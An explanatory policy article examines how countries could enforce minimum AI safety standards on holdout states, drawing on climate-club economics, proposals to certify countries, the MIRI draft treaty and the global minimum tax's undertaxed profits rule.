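# Enforcing AI safety minimums on countries that do not adopt them

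## What a backstop is and when it can work without every country

A minimum standard for AI safety is a set of duties that a group of countries agrees to impose on companies that develop AI models. The duties might include testing a new model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding its trained parameters against theft, and reporting serious accidents. A country that does not adopt the standard, or adopts it on paper but never enforces it, is a holdout. A backstop is a rule that participating countries write to take effect only where a government has failed to apply the standard itself.

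### Why a partial standard may fail

An AI model can cause harm far from the country that produced it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that people anywhere can use many models online or download them, and that someone could release a biological agent far from where an AI system helped to design it. Because a country with strict rules is still exposed to models from other countries, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, doubt that national rules can manage the risks even inside the country that passes them.

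The activity can also move. A company that finds the rules costly may train its next model in a holdout country, or lose customers to a rival that is already there. Economists call this leakage, and the fear of it can damage an agreement before any company moves. The standard example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries. The United States stayed out, partly over leakage. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recounts that Canada and Japan then worried about leakage themselves and demanded generous accounting rules as a condition of ratifying. AI regulation faces the same pressure. Ho and colleagues note that its opponents already appeal to national competitiveness, and expect the argument to gain force as the technology improves.

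### Three kinds of backstop and two measures of success

Participating countries can keep non-compliant products out. Under a market-access condition, nobody may sell a model, or perhaps a product that relies on one, unless the developer has met the standard. The EU's carbon border charge, which puts a price on the emissions behind certain imports, is a related measure.

Participating countries can also apply the missing rule themselves, in place of the country that has not adopted it. The model is the undertaxed profits rule in the global minimum tax, which lets one country collect tax that another left uncollected. Under an AI version of this secondary rule, a participating country's regulator might examine a foreign developer whose own government does not, and charge the developer for the examination.

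Countries that adopt the minimums can also use export controls to deny a holdout the inputs it needs for AI, above all the specialised chips that train and run large models. An export control works only at a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers can provide.

These tools affect different companies. A market-access condition doesn't affect a developer that sells nothing in participating countries. A secondary rule needs something those countries can act against, such as a subsidiary, a bank account or a paying customer. An export control can hurt even a developer that serves only its home market, as long as the chokepoint lasts.

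Success can mean that the holdout's firms comply or that its government joins, and a backstop that is good at achieving one may be poor at achieving the other. In climate policy, a duty on the carbon content of imports protects domestic producers against untaxed rivals, but it affects only goods that cross the border. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gives the example of American coal-fired power stations, a major source of emissions. The United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a carbon duty abroad would hardly affect them. Nordhaus therefore prefers a flat tariff on everything a non-participant exports, which ignores the carbon content of each product but puts much more pressure on the government to join. A duty on AI products would likewise hardly affect a model that a holdout's companies and agencies use only at home.

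### The free-rider problem

Nordhaus starts from free-riding: a government may reject a standard that makes everyone safer because its country can benefit from other countries' efforts without bearing the cost. In the simplest version of the model, each country weighs the cost of cutting emissions against only the damage it suffers itself. Suppose damage falls on countries in proportion to their size. If θ is a country's share of world output and γ is the damage one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, the carbon price the country will choose on its own is θγ. Ten equal countries would each choose a tenth of the price that would be best for them as a group. With countries' actual sizes, the average is about 12 percent of that price.

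The same reasoning applies to AI up to a point. A government that would bear a tenth of the harm from a dangerous model has a selfish reason to pay for about a tenth of the worthwhile precautions. But in Nordhaus's model, damage rises steadily with total emissions, so every country's cut helps a little, whereas one careless AI developer could undo the precautions of all the others. Nordhaus leaves out catastrophic thresholds and says only that they would raise different design problems. Few countries can build frontier models, the most capable of their time, so there are fewer governments to persuade, but a single holdout among them matters more.

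Voluntary agreements do little to prevent free-riding. Each new member raises the level of effort the coalition agrees to, which also raises the amount any one member would save by leaving. Nordhaus finds that when countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable.

The usual answer is a penalty from outside the problem, typically in trade. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, showed that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation, provided the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which suspends the obligations until enough countries have joined. The clause matters because exclusion from most of the world's markets does far more harm than exclusion from two small ones, and because it lets a government sign without the risk of being one of only two members. If the threat works, every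 country joins and none has to restrict trade.

Barrett also warns in the 2008 article that penalties can weaken the rest of a treaty. An agreement has to attract participants, make them comply, and ask enough of them to matter. Improving one of these tends to make another worse. For example, governments that face real penalties will try to weaken the duties. The UN's climate framework convention had nearly every country as a member, and perfect compliance, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions. An AI safety standard could easily achieve the same membership and compliance by requiring equally little.

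### What Nordhaus's climate club found

Nordhaus modeled the idea on a computer with 15 regions. Members of the imagined club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. Nordhaus used the model to look for a membership that no group of regions would want to change, and ran it for 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, with tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

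| Agreed carbon price per tonne | Penalty tariff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | No region joins |
| $25 | 1% | 9 of 15 regions join |
| $25 | 2% or more | Full participation |
| $50 | 2% | Unstable, about 3 regions at a time |
| $50 | 6% | 13 of 15 regions join |
| $100 | 9% | Unstable, about 4 regions at a time |
| $100 | 10% | Still short of full participation |

Small tariffs work well to get regions to join when the agreed carbon price is modest, but they suddenly stop working at higher prices. The cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of the tariff to an outsider does not change. At a carbon price of $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff, and few members are left to charge it. For AI, this suggests that a given backstop can support a standard only up to a certain strictness, and that a stricter standard may achieve less.

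In one case from the model, the carbon price is $25, all the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. With no tariff, joining leaves it $1.2 billion a year worse off and staying out leaves it $7.0 billion better off, so it stays out. With a 4 percent tariff, joining leaves it $35.5 billion better off and staying out leaves it $8.6 billion worse off, a difference of $44.1 billion. Most of that difference comes from the $36.7 billion the United States gains by charging the tariff to countries still outside, rather than from avoiding the penalty itself. Without that gain, joining would still be better, but only by $7.4 billion.

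### Is the penalty worth imposing?

That $36.7 billion is the weak point in applying the argument to AI. A large economy can gain from imposing a small tariff because foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices. Nordhaus relies on this and contrasts it with sanctions on Russian energy companies, which raise energy prices for the Europeans who impose them. The AI backstops look more like the energy sanctions. A country that shuts out a cheap and capable foreign model deprives its own businesses of it, and a country that withholds chips reduces its own chipmakers' sales. The effect of a 2 percent tariff therefore doesn't show that an equivalent AI rule would fill the club. Each government would still compare the cost of joining with the cost of staying out.

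Where a penalty hurts only its target, the threat alone can be enough. Barrett gives the example of the American steel tariffs of 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and its rules allowed the European Union to respond with its own tariffs. The EU's list included citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state, and its tariffs were to take effect less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. Barrett is less optimistic about penalties in general, because a penalty has to be severe to change a government's mind, and the more severe it is, the less credible the threat becomes. A penalty that enforces a standard outsiders consider unfair may start a trade war instead.

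Nordhaus assumes away the danger of retaliation, since the club's treaty forbids it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2018), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, allow retaliation and find that penalties help under narrower conditions. In the unfavourable case, every country still does best by free-riding. In the favourable case, the countries face a coordination game, in which each does better by joining only if enough others join. Nothing guarantees that they will reach that tipping point.

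They then had people play the favourable version in a laboratory, with trade and a shared benefit at stake. Some groups never tried to link the two, and some tried but failed to coordinate. Linking worked better when the players had more to lose from a breakdown in trade. The risk of a trade war was highest when a single player could impose the link on everyone, lower when a majority had to vote for it, and lowest when those who voted for it also bound themselves to do their share. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that countries which link trade to such a benefit unilaterally face, at best, a coordination game with an unreliable outcome. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled a full embargo on countries outside a climate treaty and found that in some cases it was unnecessary, useless or even harmful, while in others it would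 have held the treaty together if the threat had been credible.

All of this favours a club that is large before it threatens anyone, and whose members have already accepted the duties they want others to take on.

### A developer's choice, with numbers

A backstop can succeed through companies even if the holdout country's government does nothing. For example, a hypothetical developer in a holdout country might have revenue of $1 billion a year, with a share s coming from participating countries.

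Meeting the standard costs it a fixed $40 million a year for testing, security and audits. It also loses 5 percent of sales wherever it offers the compliant model, because releases come later and the model turns down some requests that customers would pay for. If it keeps a separate, non-compliant version for other markets, running two versions adds $30 million. If it leaves the participating markets, it forfeits its profit there, 40 cents on each dollar of sales. In millions of dollars:

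- complying everywhere costs 40 + 50 = 90, whatever s is;
- a separate compliant version costs 40 + 30 + 50s = 70 + 50s;
- leaving costs 400s.

| Share of revenue from participating markets | Comply everywhere | Separate version | Leave | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 75 | 40 | Leave |
| 30% | 90 | 85 | 120 | Separate version |
| 60% | 90 | 100 | 240 | Comply everywhere |

When s reaches 20 percent, a separate version becomes cheaper than leaving, and at 40 percent, one compliant model for the whole world becomes cheaper than two. Because s grows as countries join, a small club may only drive the developer away, while a club three times the size with the same rule changes how the developer works everywhere. When companies adopt the EU's rules worldwide for reasons like these, scholars call it the Brussels effect.

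The developer's best choice depends on the costs. If a second version costs $10 million to run, the developer keeps two versions at any share between about 14 and 80 percent. If it costs $60 million, keeping two versions is never the best choice, and the developer switches directly from leaving to complying everywhere at 22.5 percent. Under a stricter standard, with fixed costs of $120 million instead of $40 million and the second version back at $30 million, leaving is the best choice up to 42.5 percent.

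The cost of a second version depends a good deal on what the standard regulates. A developer can easily switch a filter on a chatbot's answers on for one country and off for another. A duty that covers how the developer trains a model or guards its parameters is harder to limit to one country, since an exempt version may require a second training run or a second secure facility. A second version also matters for safety, because the developer can meet the market-access condition while still running the riskier model elsewhere.

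A company that lets anyone download its model for free, or a laboratory funded by the state, has an s close to zero. It can ignore any condition on market access because it has almost no sales to lose. Losing its supply of chips, however, would harm it equally wherever its customers were.

### Which treaties achieved their aims

In a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada and colleagues looked for the effect of enforcement across treaties of all kinds. They gathered the existing quantitative evaluations of treaties among more than two countries, put the results on a common statistical scale and pooled them. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, said in an interview with Nautilus, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that about 24,000 records yielded 224 studies, of which 82 reported enough detail for pooling, and that the analysis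 covered 53 treaties.

Treaties on trade and finance achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice associated with better results outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which is a concern for the many proposed AI agreements that rely on reporting and transparency.

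It is also a correlation, and governments may attach penalties mostly to treaties they already mean to keep. The sample contains only treaties that someone had chosen to evaluate quantitatively, and Poirier and Hoffman themselves want better studies. One result fits poorly with the emphasis on enforcement. In Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, effects were much smaller when researchers measured them from ratification, and absent when they measured them from entry into force, which is when legal penalties would normally begin to apply. The team thinks this is because negotiation itself changes behaviour.

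Trade and finance treaties worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism. Barrett's account of trade suggests this is because trade runs between pairs of countries, so an injured party can withhold access from only the country that broke the rules. Safety from a dangerous AI model can't be withheld from a single country, so a backstop is an attempt to enforce safety rules by withholding something else that can be.

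### Five questions for any backstop

How well the borrowing works depends on details that differ from one regime to the next.

- What triggers the rule? It may be a country's failure to legislate, a regulator's finding about one company, or the mere arrival of a product at the border. A vague trigger invites disputes, and a political one may never fire.
- Who bears it? The cost can fall on the developer, on its customers in participating countries, or on every exporter in the holdout country, and only some of these people have any influence over the holdout's government.
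- How can a holdout escape by complying? A government needs to know which law would lift the rule, and whether participants will accept different rules of its own as good enough, a decision known as recognition of equivalence. A company needs a way to comply when its government will not.
- How do companies evade it? They may route sales through a third country, rent what they cannot buy, or relabel the product.
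- Who can retaliate, and with what? A holdout that buys little from the participants and supplies nothing they need has to put up with the rule. One that controls a large market or a chokepoint of its own can make them reconsider.

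## Proposals to certify countries for AI safety and restrict trade with the rest

The most complete design for an AI backstop comes from Trager and colleagues (2023), who propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for AI developers and certify the countries that apply them. Members would bar AI products from uncertified countries (a market-access condition) and refuse to sell those countries chips and models (an export control). The design borrows from aviation safety audits and the international lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

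### What a country would have to do

To earn a certificate, a government would have to write the standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. Its own regulator would then oversee the companies. The main reason for this arrangement is that anyone who examines a frontier model thoroughly may learn how the developer trained it, and governments don't want inspectors from a rival country to find that out. Small countries that can't afford a specialist regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies, but their governments would still have to impose any penalties.

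Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of licence that a certified country might have to require:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence for any model that takes more than, say, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. It would tell the regulator beforehand which data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside assessor would test the model for risks, and the regulator would set rules on who can use it and how the developer protects it from copying.
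- **Companies.** A company that uses more than a certain amount of computing power for training would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance.
- **Data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would have to account for every chip it buys, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away unlicensed developers.

These duties cover only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services because they expect arms control to take much longer. A certified country's military laboratory could therefore train AI systems without meeting these duties.

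Certifying countries also means that careful developers in an uncertified country lose their foreign customers, just as careless developers do. This gives the careful developers a reason to lobby their government or to move. Trager and colleagues consider letting the organization, or a leading member, inspect individual companies abroad as a condition of trade. They worry that other governments would resent these inspections and that certification would lose some of its value. Such an exception would probably get more companies to comply but reduce the pressure on their governments to join.

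### What has happened to the thresholds since 2023

Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 chips as example thresholds. Governments have mostly chosen higher figures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 set the same initial threshold. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on models above 10²⁵ operations. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than these, some as low as 10²¹.

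Meanwhile, developers went well past the 2023 figure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. One example they give is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Many of the models above 10²⁴ are open-weight, so a licensing rule introduced now would come too late to control who has them.

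The abilities covered by a fixed computation threshold also change each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁴ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²² in 2026. A safety standard would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same abilities, and each change could leave a certified country's law out of date.

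The two 2023 thresholds are also poorly matched, because an operator just below the 1,000-chip limit could host a training run that needs a licence without needing one itself. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need around two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. By the same arithmetic, 900 would need about two weeks. Trager and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and suggested measuring a data centre's total computing speed instead of counting chips. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

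### Making enforcement a condition of membership

Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so each member of an ordinary agreement would prefer that the others impose them, and often nobody does. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a country should keep its certificate only if its laws restrict AI trade with uncertified countries. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its certificate, and the other members would then have to restrict trade with it too.

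They argue that this reverses the usual collective action problem. Normally, governments have to find the political will to punish a holdout. Here the restrictions are already in each member's law, so governments that wanted to spare one would have to act together to change the rules.

This argument is persuasive for small countries but less so for large ones. Someone still has to decide that a member has stopped enforcing the rules, and withdrawing a big economy's certificate would hurt the other members about as much as imposing sanctions on it. Trager and colleagues also suggest that the organization might reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, the members whose certificates would be hardest to withdraw. The free-rider problem could reappear when members decide whether to withdraw a certificate.

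They also warn that if a key large member left, others could follow, reducing the agreement to a weaker version in which members choose whether to restrict trade, or ending it altogether. For example, a hypothetical mid-sized member has $35 billion a year in AI trade with the largest member and $30 billion with all the others. While every member is certified, leaving would cost it all $65 billion. Once the largest member leaves, staying would cost it $35 billion, because its own law would block that trade, while leaving would cost only $30 billion. It would then leave too, and the next country would face the same choice with fewer members left to trade with.

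A version of Barrett's minimum participation clause might stop this by suspending the trade restrictions whenever the members' share of the world market falls below an agreed level. But one or two large members could then cause the restrictions to be suspended for everyone by leaving.

### Following one product through customs

The scope of the import bar is unclear. In one passage, Trager and colleagues apply it to "relevant AI products" whose supply chains run through uncertified countries. In another, they propose that members require any AI involved in developing a product to have been trained in a certified country. The second version could cover nearly all manufactured goods.

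Suppose a company makes an electric drill in a certified country, and one of its engineers used a model from a holdout to write the motor's control code and make the casing lighter. The finished drill contains no AI. When it arrives at another member's port, a customs officer can open the box and read the invoice and certificate of origin, which show the country where the company made the drill. The officer could demand a list of the AI models the designers used, but would have no way to check it.

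A regulator could investigate the manufacturer. If the engineer used an online service, the company's accounts should show payments to the provider. The provider's logs would be more useful, but they are in the holdout country. If the engineer downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on an office computer, only the manufacturer could have a record of it. The regulator would then have to investigate the suppliers of the battery, the switch and the motor in the same way.

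Trager and colleagues discuss chain-of-custody auditing, which forestry schemes use to follow certified wood from one trader to the next. They note that it suits goods that look the same whether or not they are certified, and that techniques exist for marking digital files. But an auditor can check a sawmill by comparing how much certified timber it buys with how much it sells, and this doesn't work for AI because a model can help with any number of products without being used up. A company in a certified country could also take an open-weight model from an uncertified country, train it a little further and rename it, and officials would have to decide where the result was "trained".

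Checking is easier when the model is part of the product. If the drill had a voice assistant, a regulator could see which online service it contacts, or compare the model stored inside it with known models. A chatbot sold over the internet never passes through customs, but regulators can find out who offers it and act against the local companies that host it or process its payments. An import ban looks workable for AI services and products that contain a model, but for products merely designed with AI, it would depend on honest declarations. Heavy fines and the risk of an employee reporting the company might keep large manufacturers honest, but probably not thousands of small suppliers.

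The export half of the design is easier to police because chips are physical objects. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of computing hardware, records of every change of ownership, identity checks on buyers, and checks on where the chips are after the sale. Such records could help to show where someone might have trained a large model, but they would not show which products, such as drills, the model helped to design.

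### Regulating the companies that use the model

Regulators can avoid much of the tracing problem by starting with the businesses that use AI models. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish the few countries where companies develop the leading models from the many where businesses deploy them, for example by adapting a model for a hospital or a bank. They argue that the second group of countries can enforce rules on deployers without help from the developer's home country, because local courts can reach them.

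Their argument depends on how the market develops. Building a frontier model takes enormous resources, but adapting one is much like ordinary software development, so they expect many small and medium-sized deployers. A regulator would then face less lobbying and less competition for skilled staff from a few giant companies. Companies that follow the rules would want their rivals to do the same, and could sue those that don't. Deployers would also favour rules for developers, because they want safer models and want developers to share the liability.

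A backstop could allow hospitals, banks and other businesses to use only models whose developers meet the minimum standard. An inspector can find out which model a hospital runs far more easily than a customs officer can find out which model helped design an imported drill. A foreign developer that refused to meet the standard would lose those customers, even if its own government did nothing.

Hacker and colleagues recognise that rules for deployers can't deal with every risk from general-purpose models. Such rules can't prevent an accident during training or the theft of a model abroad, and criminals will ignore them. The expectation that there will be many small deployers may also be wrong. When people use a chatbot through the developer's own app, the developer is also the deployer, and the regulator again faces a powerful foreign company.

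Only a few jurisdictions can enforce their rules against such companies. Hacker and colleagues advise the rest to work together in the international bodies that write technical standards, where each country's standards organisation usually has one vote. They also suggest that countries could gain bargaining power as large buyers of AI.

### Who could found the group

Trager and colleagues would like broad membership but accept that a smaller group of aligned countries may have to start. Such a club could move faster, and its members would share sensitive information more readily, but other countries would be less likely to see its standards as legitimate. Which countries join also matters a great deal. Trager and colleagues reproduce figures for private AI investment in 2022, showing $47.4 billion for the United States, $13.4 billion for China and $4.4 billion for Britain, in third place.

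If the United States stayed out, members would have to choose between admitting uncertified American models and cutting their own businesses off from them. If China stayed out, members could still control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, but Chinese developers could keep working with the chips they already have and those China makes.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped advancing, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not try to restrain others, they think the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These estimates assume a complete halt, but a minimum standard that delays each new model by a few weeks would give up much less of a lead, so a group of only some countries would be easier to sustain.

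### Treaty drafts that start with both powers

The MIRI draft makes the United States and China the first members of the council that runs the agreement. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². They would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. Members could buy chips from one another freely but would need the council's unanimous approval to buy chip-making machines, because a country might join, build a factory and then withdraw.

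Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues say members could end this too. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes banning imports of AI services developed in non-member countries, to limit leakage to less careful companies there. The team wants to reward countries that join with access to members' computing power, and poorer ones with technical help.

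As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage or destroy a non-member's AI hardware if there is credible evidence that the country is trying to build superintelligence. The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation has that aim. Members could therefore attack a non-member for training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, although they would first have to try measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency.

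A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules may fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder agreement, a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above a threshold as long as government AI safety institutes found the risks acceptable, and governments would have to pause any project that failed this test. The treaty includes no trade restrictions on non-members, but Scholefield and colleagues consider trade one of the two most promising incentives for joining, alongside a share in AI's benefits, and they discuss the certification plan with approval. They also say the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, so they too leave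 open what other countries should do if either refuses.

### An American ban

The United States could also start by passing its own law. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying a superintelligent system, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place.

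The ban on deployment matters most for foreign developers. If it covers everyone who offers a system in the United States, it would bar Chinese companies as well as American ones from selling superintelligence to Americans. Enforcing the ban against a company with no American office or assets would be difficult, especially if the company let people download the model.

The Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence would direct the United States to pursue international agreements on development in other countries, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. This duty to negotiate would not penalize countries that refuse to agree. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for the bill was unclear when the sponsors announced it.

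Sanders had already introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), that would stop data centre construction until Congress passes AI safeguards. Congress.wiki, which summarises legislation, lists export controls on high-end AI hardware among the bill's measures.

### A coalition of middle powers

If both the United States and China refuse, the founders would have to be middle powers, such as Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Canada. Some advocates of a halt want these countries to use trade restrictions to press everyone else, including the superpowers, to accept limits like those in the MIRI draft. These advocates don't assume many countries will join at first. A superpower could offer individual members better terms to leave, so they suggest very heavy penalties for defecting. They also rely on members believing that superintelligence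 threatens their survival, though few governments have said they believe this.

Other proposals are more modest. An essay from the Asia Research Institute, *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, recommends that middle powers join as many AI safety groupings as they can and keep trying to bring in both superpowers. It predicts that old alliances and distrust of Beijing will push Western allies towards Silicon Valley first. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against building their own frontier models, because catching up with the United States would be very hard. It suggests they keep their leverage through industries that powerful AI will need, including semiconductors.

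In theory, the governments of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together cut off almost all new supply of advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are among the three that dominate the memory that AI chips need. But American companies design most of the chips, Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and all four companies would lose some of their best customers.

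Middle powers can more easily set conditions on access to their own markets, as long as those markets together are large enough that foreign developers would rather comply than leave.

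## The undertaxed profits rule: how it works and which countries it moved

The undertaxed profits rule is the closest real model for a secondary rule, and is part of the global minimum tax. More than 135 countries and territories agreed on the outline of this tax in October 2021 through a forum run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that drafts many international tax rules. Under the agreement, a large multinational group should pay at least 15 percent tax on its profit in every country where it operates. A group counts as large if its worldwide revenue exceeded €750 million in at least two of the last four years.

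The agreement left each government free to decide whether to adopt the tax. As Vella (2025) explains in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation*, governments promised only to follow the common rules if they adopted it and to accept that others might apply it. The scheme therefore had to work even if many governments never adopted the tax.

### The order of collection

A group calculates its top-up tax separately for each country. It divides the income tax it pays there by the profit its accounts show there, after some adjustments. If the result is below 15 percent, the shortfall is the top-up rate. The group applies that rate to its profit in the country, minus an exclusion for real activity, which is a percentage of its payroll plus a percentage of its tangible assets there. The percentages began at 10 for payroll and 8 for assets, and both will fall to 5 by 2033.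 A group can therefore exclude much of the profit from a factory, but none from a shell company with no staff or tangible assets.

Governments can then collect the top-up tax in a fixed order:

1. The low-tax country may collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company may collect it from the parent. The official name for this is the income inclusion rule, but "parent-country rule" is clearer. If the parent's country has no such rule, the country of an intermediate holding company may collect instead.
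3. If nobody has collected by then, the undertaxed profits rule allows any adopting country where the group has a subsidiary or branch to collect the tax there.

The parent-country rule covers only a group's foreign subsidiaries. The undertaxed profits rule also covers lightly taxed profit in the parent's own country, as Cui (2024) points out in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*. It is therefore the only one of the three rules that lets foreign governments respond to what a holdout's companies earn at home.

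### A worked example

Suppose a group has its parent in a holdout country and a subsidiary in a low-tax country, and neither country has adopted any of the rules. The subsidiary earns €100 million and pays €5 million in tax, a rate of 5 percent, so the top-up rate is 10 percent. The exclusion for real activity is €20 million. The top-up tax is 10 percent of the remaining €80 million, or €8 million.

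The group also has subsidiaries in two countries, A and B, that apply the undertaxed profits rule. The OECD's model rules divide the €8 million between them, half by number of employees and half by the value of tangible assets:

A's share = ½ × (employees in A ÷ employees in all adopting countries) + ½ × (tangible assets in A ÷ tangible assets in all adopting countries)

| Country | Employees | Tangible assets | Share | Tax collected |
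|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | €100 million | ½ × 60% + ½ × 25% = 42.5% | €3.4 million |
| B | 400 | €300 million | ½ × 40% + ½ × 75% = 57.5% | €4.6 million |

The formula counts only countries that apply the undertaxed profits rule. The group could employ another 50,000 people elsewhere without changing either share.

If B repeals the rule, its employees and assets drop out of the formula. A then has 100 percent of what remains and collects the whole €8 million. The group pays exactly as much as before, and B has given up €4.6 million without doing the group any favour. The same thing happens at each earlier step:

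| Countries applying the rules | Who collects the €8 million |
|---|---|
| A and B | A €3.4 million, B €4.6 million |
| A only | A |
| A, B and the parent's country | The parent's country |
| A, B, the parent's country and the low-tax country | The low-tax country |
| None | Nobody |

The rule therefore doesn't need universal adoption. A group escapes only if it keeps every parent company, subsidiary and branch out of the adopting countries, which is hard once those countries include several big markets. In 2024 the OECD expected the parent-country and undertaxed profits rules to cover 90 percent of large multinationals by 2025, though American groups have since won an exemption from both. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, argued in 2022 that once enough countries had joined, staying out would mean that "you leave money on the table for other countries to collect".

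Country A can only raise the tax bill of the subsidiary on its own territory, usually by refusing to let it deduct some of its costs, because A has no power over the money in the low-tax country. If A's corporate tax rate is 20 percent, it has to refuse €40 million of deductions to collect €8 million. If the subsidiary has only €15 million of deductions to refuse, A collects €3 million that year and carries the other €5 million forward, following the method in a guide for practitioners, *The Under-Taxed Payments Rule*. One adopting country can therefore collect the whole sum in principle, but this may take years if the group does little business there, and the group may prefer to close the subsidiary.

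### Who adopted the rules

In *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) made the first systematic count of adoption. They compiled data on 223 tax systems, including dependent territories such as Jersey, and found information about adoption for 218 of them.

| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | 35 | 54 | 62 |
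| Parent-country rule | 32 | 46 | 47 |
| Undertaxed profits rule | 0 | 31 | 33 |

By 2026, 155 of the 218 had adopted none of the three. They included the United States, China and India, although all three countries had backed the 2021 agreement.

The European Union drove much of the adoption of the undertaxed profits rule. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2022/2523* (2022) requires member states to introduce both this rule and the parent-country rule, although states with few parent companies may wait. In Koch and colleagues' country list, 22 of the 33 countries with the undertaxed profits rule are EU members. The other eleven are Australia, Britain, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, North Macedonia, Norway, South Korea, Thailand and Turkey. This is a sizeable group of middle powers, but it falls far short of the self-reinforcing adoption that the rule's designers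 hoped for, and only two countries joined in 2026.

The domestic top-up tax spread further, including to places that had built their economies on low taxes. Of the 33 tax systems with a headline corporate rate below 15 percent in 2021, 16 had a domestic top-up tax by 2026, while only five had the undertaxed profits rule. The count slightly understates the change because it treats Bermuda as having adopted nothing. In 2025 Bermuda introduced a 15 percent corporate tax that applies only to groups above the €750 million threshold, with much the same effect as a top-up tax. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands adopted neither measure and introduced no comparable tax.

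According to Cui, the low-tax governments of Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong all made clear that they would introduce a domestic top-up tax only because it would reduce what their multinationals owed elsewhere. If a company is going to pay 15 percent anyway, its host government has a reason to collect the money itself.

The rules have had little effect on Chinese companies so far. Koch and colleagues examined five of the largest, including Tencent and Alibaba, which also develop AI models. All five have subsidiaries in countries that apply at least one of the rules. But Tencent, Alibaba and the bank ICBC told investors they expected no material effect, and the carmaker BYD set aside about €1.2 million, roughly 0.02 percent of its profit. One reason is that some of these groups already pay more than 15 percent tax overall. Another is that the five largest destinations for Chinese foreign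 investment, which together receive over 70 percent of it, did not have the undertaxed profits rule.

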